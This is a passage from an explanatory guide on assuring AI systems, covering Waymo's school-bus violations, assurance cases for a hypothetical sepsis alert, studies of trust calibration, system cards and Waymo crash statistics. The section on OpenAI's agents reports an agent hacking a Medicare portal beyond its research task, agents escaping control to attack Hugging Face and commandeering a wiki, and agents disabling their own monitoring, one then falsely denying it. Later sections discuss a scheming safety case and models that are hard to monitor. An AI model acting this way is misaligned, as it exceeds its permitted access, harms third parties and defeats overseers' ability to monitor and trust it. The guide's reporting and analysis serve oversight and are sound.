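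Five of the 19 violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo assured the district that it had updated the software, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that can't explain a 20th citation on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo told the district that the problem was fixed. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, Education Week (2026) reported.

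The assistant's wrong answer in January caused a violation in a different way from the fault Waymo had corrected, so the cars could have passed a re-test for the old fault alone. A better re-test would count how often the cars pass stopped school buses for any reason. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. The citations and the district's counts don't include the number of buses the cars encountered, so the rate can't be calculated from them.

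In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. In Austin, 14 of the first 19 violations came before the letter of 5 November, so NHTSA is probably counting other incidents too. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays and citations depend on someone recording the violation.

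### OpenAI's agents

Waymo noticed its fault within days of the software's wide release. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took up to eight weeks to discover that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. Someone had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency and then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents released in parliament:

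| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

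OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it could do because it had kept records. A live alarm would have caught the breach much sooner. The company then took four weeks to tell the agency, and it wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the email went unread for almost 36 hours. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response. The government was also slow to pass on the news, which took nine days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office.

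A developer can avoid much of this by setting a deadline for telling those affected, in addition to any legal deadline, and by phoning a named person instead of relying on a general inbox. The first notice can be short, because the owner of a website needs to know about a break-in before the developer can fully explain it.

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports another late disclosure, in which OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about agents that took over the site and used it as a message board. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had seen the episode as misalignment similar to examples it had already shared, and that developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The lack of a standard may excuse OpenAI's uncertainty about what to publish, but it is a weak reason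 for not telling the site's owner.

OpenAI was more open about a July incident in which its agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and two independent research firms published their own the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). This total depends on how hard OpenAI looked for cases and which ones it chose to publish, so it can't be used to compare OpenAI with a developer that has published nothing.

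*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* groups the causes of such incidents into three types: faults in the system, such as flawed training data; circumstances, such as malicious instructions planted in a web page; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. In the Medicare breach, the missing safeguards were a fault in the system, and the portal's vulnerability was a circumstance. The agent may also have made a reasoning error by treating a research task as permission to break in. Repairing the portal protects that website, but the other two causes could still lead the agent to attack a different one.

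Agents can interfere with monitoring too. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the most capable models are also getting harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Developers should therefore keep logs, alarms and the means of stopping an agent on systems that the agent can't change.

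## Arguing from the evidence that the system is acceptable

The developers of the hypothetical sepsis alert now have test results and a monitoring plan, and the hospital's managers have to decide whether to switch the alert on. To decide, they need both the test results and an explanation of why those results make the alert acceptable on these wards, with these patients and staff. An assurance case sets out that explanation step by step, so that a reader who disagrees can point to the step they think fails.

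### The parts of an assurance case

The argument's top-level claim is the one the developers want others to accept, such as "The alert is acceptable for use on this hospital's adult wards for the next year". The context specifies what the claim covers, including the software version, the clinical definition of sepsis, the two patient groups and the hospital's limits. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) points out that no such claim holds everywhere. For example, even a sound aircraft isn't safe if an untrained civilian flies it.

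The top claim is supported by sub-claims that are specific enough to check, and the sub-claims are supported by evidence. The ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, adds arguments that explain why the evidence supports a claim, and assumptions that the writer takes as true without further backing.

Writers sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for placing evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Leaving out the argument would also hide the main weakness of the sepsis alert. The observed gap between the groups was 2 points and the limit is 5, so the evidence seems to support the fairness claim. The developers would find the problem when they tried to explain why an observed gap of 2 points shows that the true gap is below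 5.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Some defeaters contradict a claim, as when a review of old records finds many group B cases that the alert missed. Others cast doubt on the evidence, as when the recorded diagnoses leave out some of group B's cases. A defeater can also be a reason that sound evidence may not support the claim. For example, last year's patients may not resemble next year's once a maternity unit opens. The developers record each defeater with their answer to it, which may be new evidence, a change to the alert, or a named person's decision to accept the remaining risk.

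Engineers often draw the case as a diagram. The best-known notation is goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles hold the claims, which GSN calls goals, and arrows run down from each goal to its support. Parallelograms hold the strategies for dividing goals into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom show which pieces of evidence are used. Boxes with rounded ends hold the context, and ovals marked "A" hold assumptions. A hollow diamond under a goal means the goal still needs support.

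### A case for the sepsis alert

The alert's diagram would start with the top claim and a strategy of arguing over the hospital's limits and the main hazards. It might then have these five sub-claims, with invented evidence at roughly the 95% level:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The alert misses at most 15% of sepsis cases | Safety test: upper bound of 14.3% | Yes |
| Group B's miss rate exceeds group A's by at most 5 points | Same test: upper bound of 6.2 points at best | No |
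| Nurses get at most 3 false alarms per shift on average | Silent run on current patients: average of 1.8, upper bound of 2.3 | Yes |
| When the laboratory feed breaks, the software pages a nurse at least 99% of the time | 300 test disconnections, 300 pages | Yes |
| If group B's miss rate rises to 35%, an alarm goes off within six months | Simulated faults: alarm in time in about 95% of runs | Yes |

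The second sub-claim lacks support, so the top claim does too. In the diagram, the developers would put a hollow diamond under the second sub-claim. They can't repair the case by deleting that sub-claim. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which describes a widely used method for building such cases, warns against removing sub-claims because the remaining ones no longer guarantee the top claim. Here, an alert could meet the other four sub-claims and still be unacceptable to group B.

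The evidence does support the more modest top claim that a trial would help staff find more cases in both groups. Even with Hoeffding's inequality, the upper bound on group B's miss rate is 20.7%, well below the 30% of cases that staff might miss without the alert. This argument assumes that staff don't already do much better than average for group B, and the hospital would have to check that assumption.

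### Joining fairness to safety

Fairness is one of five sub-claims in the case for the alert. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places it higher, in an ethical argument at the top of a set of modules. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Below the ethical argument, the York team puts a system argument that covers hazards, staff and surroundings. Below that is a model argument that covers data and test results, with one version for single-purpose models and another for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

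The main claim of the ethical argument concerns justice, and is that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are shared equitably among everyone affected. The developers have to show that no group bears the risks without benefiting and that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. The safety results are part of the evidence for this claim, so a hospital couldn't use a low overall miss rate to excuse an alert that leads to many needless antibiotics and few early warnings for one group.

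Habli and colleagues also want links between the modules. In their example, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care might wrongly suggest a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose pressure is already high. The clinical argument that this risk is under control depends partly on penalizing such recommendations during training. If an engineer changes the penalty, someone should re-examine the clinical claim.

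The BIG argument is less helpful for setting numerical limits. Habli and colleagues concede that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements. A hospital that follows their approach must justify its 5-point limit to patients, but it has to find its own reasons for choosing 5 rather than 3.

Kaas and colleagues, from York and the Alan Turing Institute, make fairness the top claim of a separate case. Their example is a tool that predicts which people with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. A statistical fairness measure supports only some of the sub-claims. Others concern who took part in the design and whether the tool's explanations make sense to people, so meeting minutes can count as evidence.

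This broader view can reveal problems that a test of the finished model would miss. The diabetes tool's developers used 42,000 of 476,000 patient records for training and testing. A fairness case should show that this selection didn't leave out the kinds of patients who rarely see a doctor. If it left them out, a test on the selected records couldn't show how well the tool works for those patients.

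Sabuncuoglu and colleagues, also at the Turing Institute, added a way to keep a fairness case up to date. People with different roles first agree on the claims. Software then collects evidence from model cards and data cards, standard summaries of a model's performance and training data. The software can confirm that someone has reported a gap between groups, but people must decide whether it is the right gap to measure. The researchers illustrated the method with a finance case study, but the study doesn't show how the method would work in a company with a reason to leave bad results off its cards.

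With the Turing approach, a hospital would write a fairness case and a safety case in the same form. The ICO also lists fairness and safety as separate goals. Separating them gives fairness proper attention, but a conflict between the two cases may go unnoticed. For example, if the developers raise group A's threshold to close the gap, the fairness case looks stronger, but the alert misses more patients. The BIG argument handles this better because it requires someone to justify the trade-off.

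*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates for safety cases. The team, mostly from Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies. In many of them, researchers claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was, and at most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring in use. The templates therefore require developers to state their thresholds, the quality of their evidence and the changes that require a new check. Four patterns cover common problems, such as systems that keep changing and tasks with no agreed correct answer.

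The team's worked example also shows how a template can go wrong. In a government pilot, the language model GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for contracts. The top claim was that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. In a trial on 200 synthetic bids, reviewers were inconsistent 2.8% of the time with the AI and 3.0% without it, both below the 5% limit.

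These figures measure reliability. Two reviewers can agree perfectly while both undervalue bids from small firms, so a claim that the system is fair needs separate evidence, such as the scores that equally good bids from large and small firms receive. Lee and colleagues say they also measured fairness, but the figures in their argument cover only inconsistency. A claim that the system is both fair and safe needs a sub-claim and evidence for each property.

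### How doubts add up

Suppose the developers collect enough group B cases to support the second sub-claim, so that the managers are 95% confident in each of the five. They can't be 95% confident in the top claim, because it needs all five to be true. According to *Assurance 2.0*, the doubt about a claim is at most the sum of the doubts about its sub-claims. The guaranteed confidence is therefore

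1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75%

To guarantee 95% overall, the developers need 99% confidence in each sub-claim:

1 − 5 × 0.01 = 95%

The 75% is the worst case, in which no two sub-claims are false at the same time. If the five were independent, the managers' confidence would be 0.95⁵, or 77%, which is hardly better.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied this arithmetic to a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. Each of the fragment's seven components needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%, and a full case has many more components. They doubt that anyone can reach such confidence in a claim that depends on predicting how people will use a system, although several independent arguments for the same claim might help.

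These percentages describe how strongly someone believes a claim, which a statistical test doesn't measure. The safety test limits how often an unacceptable alert would pass by chance. To get from that limit to 95% belief, the managers also have to trust the assumptions behind the test.

An assumption that several claims share can greatly change the overall confidence. Suppose each 95% figure assumes that the hospital's sepsis diagnoses are correct, but there is a 10% chance that the diagnoses miss so many group B cases that the top claim is false. The guaranteed confidence in the top claim then falls from 75% to 0.9 × 75%, or 67.5%. Testing the alert on more cases diagnosed the same way could never raise that confidence above 90%. The developers would do better to have doctors review a sample of hospital stays for missed cases.

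The effect is different if each 95% figure already allows for the shared doubt. In the extreme case, where the five claims can only fail together, there is a 95% chance that all five are true. A reader needs to know which assumptions each percentage depends on before combining the percentages.

Shared assumptions also weaken backup evidence. Suppose a test on old records and a silent run on current patients each have a 10% chance of misleading the developers about the miss rate. If the two are independent, both mislead only 1% of the time. If the same faulty diagnoses account for half of each 10% chance, both mislead about 5% of the time, so the second test adds much less protection than it would if the two were independent.

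Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates easier to reproduce by having language models play a panel of experts. But models trained on similar text may miss the same things, so their agreement may be weak evidence. The team found confidence hard to quantify, but thought that trying to quantify it could improve a case.

A single percentage also doesn't show whether the doubt comes from bad results or from a lack of results. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) separates the two by dividing each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1 (an assumption might get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1). Before the extra cases arrived, the alert's fairness claim would have had high uncertainty and little disbelief, a sign that more data might resolve the doubt.

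### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim was that the model was unable to cause severe harm by "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six external reviewers examined the argument and published their findings in April 2026 (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*).

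The reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI governance taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used the Assurance 2.0 method, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

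Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns, so that they wouldn't all follow the same line of thought. The team then drew up its own list of ways severe harm could occur, searched the whole argument for defeaters and weighed the evidence. It also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case is inadequate. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because a developer tends to look for evidence that it is.

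They found the top claim too vague to assess. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also the tools and memory around it. They also didn't know whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not published a hazard analysis with the case either.

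The reviewers also challenged the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike crash is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm.

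The reviewers found DeepMind's test results somewhat more convincing. They thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use, which is the claim that matters for safety.

How much these gaps matter depends on what the document was for. The reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind used it to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 or wrote it only as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which is a demanding standard for exploratory research. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument and said its shortcomings reflected the state of the field. But if DeepMind did use it to make that decision, the company relied on a claim whose scope outside experts couldn't determine.

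### Paper safety

Confirmation bias is an old problem with safety cases. The people who write them usually want the system approved, and may stop looking once they have enough favourable evidence. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to be self-fulfilling, because their writers set out to argue that the equipment was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. Some documents were long mainly to justify the consultants' invoices, and he warned of "a false comfort in complexity" after seeing GSN diagrams that were yards long.

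Even so, Haddon-Cave thought safety cases were invaluable when used properly. His inquiry's report concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the Nimrod's fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. That judgement concerns one accident and was made with hindsight. He recommended shorter documents, written in-house with the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to his statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases.

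Making a challenger independent is not enough to prevent bias in a safety case. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) names QinetiQ in that role, alongside BAE Systems and the ministry team that drew up the case. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving outside challengers the explicit goal of finding flaws. DeepMind's reviewers had that goal, but they lacked access to unpublished evidence, and a company rushing to release a model may not want to wait three months for an answer.

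Writing down defeaters makes awkward doubts harder to forget. Barrett and colleagues suggest prioritizing them by how likely each doubt is to be right, how much it would weaken the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. But listing defeaters can also become a formality. DeepMind listed several weaknesses in its own case and maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers found no estimate of the risks those weaknesses left and no explanation of why those risks were acceptable.

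Another criticism is that AI developers write their safety cases too late. Feakins and colleagues say most published proposals focus on justifying a finished model at release. They want developers to start the case when a project begins and maintain it until the system is retired. They give the same reply to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases distort people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A case started early can guide that collection. If the sepsis alert's developers had written down the fairness claim before training, they could have worked out how many group B cases they needed while there was still time to find them.

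Software can help keep a case current. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a prototype that updates the evidence as a system's parts change and blocks any release that breaks a set policy. Similar software for the alert's case could mark the fairness claim and the top claim as defeated if the monitoring score for the gap reached 20. But it would enforce only the conditions someone had written down. For example, it would not reopen the case when the maternity unit opened unless the context specified which kinds of patients the claim covered.

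There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Such evidence is hard to get because an industry tends to change many things at once after a disaster. For example, Britain's offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and it is difficult to tell how much of any later improvement is due to them.

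There is even less evidence for AI. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update published that November, reports that AI companies make limited and inconsistent use of safety cases, and that it is disputed whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI. It also reports that even leading companies often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. Without one, they can't learn which of their claims an incident has disproved, or whether anyone had listed the cause as a defeater.

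## Reporting the evidence to users and the public

The assurance case gives the hypothetical hospital's managers what they need to decide about the sepsis alert. Nurses won't read it, but they still have to decide how much to rely on the alert. A nurse who trusts the alert too much may skip a check because it is silent, and one who trusts it too little may ignore a true warning.

Developers should therefore aim for trust that matches the system's reliability, which researchers call calibrated trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter definition from research on automation, in which the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. By this definition, trust that comes from a glossy brochure isn't calibrated, even if the alert it promotes is reliable.

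### What to tell whom

The nurses use the alert, so they need to know what to do when it goes off, what they can conclude when it doesn't, and in which cases it doesn't work. Patients need to know that the hospital uses software to look for sepsis, that they can call a nurse whatever the software shows, and where they can complain. The managers and technicians who operate the alert need the most detail. They should have the software version, the threshold, the definition of sepsis, the results for each group, a list of the patients left out of the tests, and the changes that would make the results out of date.

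A notice for the nurses could be as short as this (the figures come from the invented tests):

> The sepsis alert warns you when a patient on an adult ward may be developing sepsis. A patient can have sepsis even if there is no alert, so keep doing your usual checks on everyone. In our tests, the alert missed 80 of 800 cases in group A and 24 of 200 in group B. We do not yet have enough cases to show that it works about as well for group B as for group A. Expect about two false alarms per shift, and examine the patient before you call a doctor. If laboratory results stop arriving, the software will page you. Use the checklist until they return. If you think the alert missed a patient, tell the patient safety officer.

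The notice gives counts because "12%" alone would not show how few group B cases the developers had. It also states that the fairness requirement is still unproven, which the managers may be reluctant to publish.

### Warnings, explanations and feedback

Even a clear warning may not change what people do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those people trusted it slightly less than people who saw no banner, but they felt about as sure that they had been in the right and were no more willing to make amends. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, because the confidence interval included a reduction of up to 0.19 standard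 deviations in people's sense of being right, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

Telling people about a system's weaknesses in advance did little in a medical setting either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Some first saw an introduction showing how blurring or rotating a photo could change the AI's answer. The introduction had small and inconsistent effects on how closely their trust matched the AI's performance. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in that match, and the introduction added only about 3%.

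Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with a system matters more than information given beforehand. That may be true, but their measure partly builds in this result. They measured the distance between people's trust and the AI's performance, and for most comparisons they used its performance on the cases those people saw. That distance would differ between sets of cases even if everyone gave the same ratings.

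Explanations can improve people's decisions without helping them notice errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were fairly priced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw a written explanation, and some saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photos and from the car's specifications, as well as its overall verdict.

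| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Overruled the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points, but only because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right. The separate verdicts had a similar effect. They changed overall accuracy by

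0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1 = 2.2 points

which is small enough to be chance. If people had responded in the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, the separate verdicts would have made their decisions slightly worse:

0.5 × 4.9 − 0.5 × 6.1 = −0.6 points

The AI's verdicts influenced people only when its verdict from the photos matched its verdict from the specifications. People seem to have taken this agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and, by design, the AI was no more accurate when they agreed.

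Displaying the AI's confidence has had mixed results too. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people a language model's answers to eight hard medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Highlighting low-confidence words made people agree with the model more, and showing a score for each step of its reasoning made them check other sources less. Neither display reliably improved their accuracy, nor did a single score for the whole answer.

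People get much better at judging an AI's answers when they find out whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), people judged 50 times whether an AI's answer was correct, using only its stated confidence, and were told each time whether it was. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. The task was fairly easy to learn, since an ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time. Few real systems have such informative confidence scores.

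Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of feedback in ordinary conversation by having participants discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of bad advice persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the good chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad one 48%, so people showed no sign of noticing which chatbot was misleading them.

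Expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough to replace feedback. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

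Evidence that users can check for themselves also seems to help. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), verifiable sources reduce overreliance when a language model is wrong and support reliance when it is right. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%. For the sepsis alert, the software could show the readings that triggered it, such as a rising pulse, so the nurse can take them again at the bedside.

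The hospital could also send each ward a monthly list of true alerts, false alarms and missed cases. Nurses already see the false alarms, but without the list they may never hear that a patient the alert missed on their shift fell ill on the next one.

### Model cards and system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with each model. The card would describe the model's intended uses, test data and limitations. It would also give separate results for groups such as women and men, or people with lighter and darker skin, and for combinations of these groups.

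AI laboratories now publish much longer system cards, which can also cover the filters and monitoring around a model. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the card for those two Anthropic models is more than 200 pages long. Few users will read that much, so the card mainly reaches researchers, journalists and companies that build on the models.

These cards include unfavorable results. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions added on Anthropic's own website improved the results. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with additional filters, so readers have to check which version and safeguards produced each figure. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder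 to monitor than its predecessor, and discussed how a model's awareness of being tested limits what the tests can show.

Outsiders can challenge what a company publishes. *GPT-6 Astra*, another LessWrong review, calls some of the claims in OpenAI's card unjustified, including one about the model's inability to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI's shorter summary, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as significantly more robust than its predecessor against attempts to get around its safeguards. Users also need the failure rate itself, because a model that fails half as often as the last one could fail once in ten attacks or once in ten thousand.

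The cards cover fairness more narrowly than Mitchell proposed. In another system card, Anthropic covers political even-handedness, stereotypes in answers to questions, and election integrity under the heading of bias. These tests are worthwhile, but a model could do well on all of them and still refuse harmless requests from one group more often than from another.

Companies also leave out basic facts about their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In the latest edition, from December, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and three other companies got no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Most companies disclosed little about their training data, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether any group of people is missing from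 it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 41, down 17 points from the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the drop comes from changes in the index, which added new indicators and made some old ones stricter. It also added four companies that averaged only 21.5, and without them the overall average would have been about 50. But companies also became less cooperative, with only 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024. The index measures disclosure, so a company with a high score could still have an unsafe model.

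### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's public data are a good example of detailed reporting. Waymo compares its driverless taxis with human drivers over the same distance, and by June 2026 that distance had reached 271.3 million miles. Its published rates and differences imply roughly these counts:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
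| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

The rate of crashes causing serious injuries is 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. The data include crashes that were another driver's fault.

Three crashes is a small enough count that chance could noticeably affect the estimated reduction. Waymo computes its confidence intervals with an exact Poisson method, which suits counts of rare, independent events. The 3 observed serious crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. If we treat the human figure as exact, that range implies a reduction of 85% to 99%. The same calculation for pedestrians gives 84% to 97%. The human figure adds little uncertainty because it is based on billions of miles.

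The evidence is weaker for individual cities. Waymo has had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but cars no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of the same record.

### Building the human benchmark

The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo uses records from the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense parts of a city.

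The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's cars mostly crash with vehicles outside its fleet, so the second rate is the fair comparison. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo with the lower number would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

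Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, which cover even minor contact. People often don't report crashes to the police, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate by about 47% (1/0.68). Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is still large. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against its cars.

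Outside researchers can check much of this, because Waymo publishes its mileage and the federal report number of every crash it counts. Its method has also passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark over the first 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

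### What the record leaves open

The benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars. That makes it the right comparison for judging Waymo's effect on today's roads, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

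A crash counts only if the Waymo vehicle was part of the collision. If another driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, the crash isn't in Waymo's total. This rule matches the police records, which don't list untouched vehicles, but it could hide harm that driverless cars cause by stopping in odd places. The count of serious crashes may also rise later, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one in time.

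The totals combine every software version Waymo has used, so a new fault may hardly change them. The cars that drove past stopped school buses appear in these data only if they hit something. Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically clear result. Before each release, Waymo uses tests and a safety case, not this record, to decide whether the cars are safe enough.

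Waymo's results page doesn't break down the pedestrian crashes by the injured person's age, sex or skin tone. Age matters because camera-based detectors in published tests missed children far more often than adults, though Waymo's cars also use other sensors. But seven crashes are too few to show whether the cars are less safe around children than around adults. Suppose children would have been injured in 9.3 of the 93 crashes expected with human drivers, and were injured in two of Waymo's. Waymo would then have had 78% fewer crashes with children, with a confidence interval from 22% to 97%. Waymo could still publish the ages, and add near misses with children, which are more common than injuries.

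### Selective reporting

Developers can mislead people with accurate numbers, for example by running many tests and reporting only the best result. Suppose a new chatbot is exactly as good as the old one, and chance typically moves the difference between their scores by 2 points on each benchmark. A developer who runs ten benchmarks and publishes only the best result will report an improvement of about 3 points on average.

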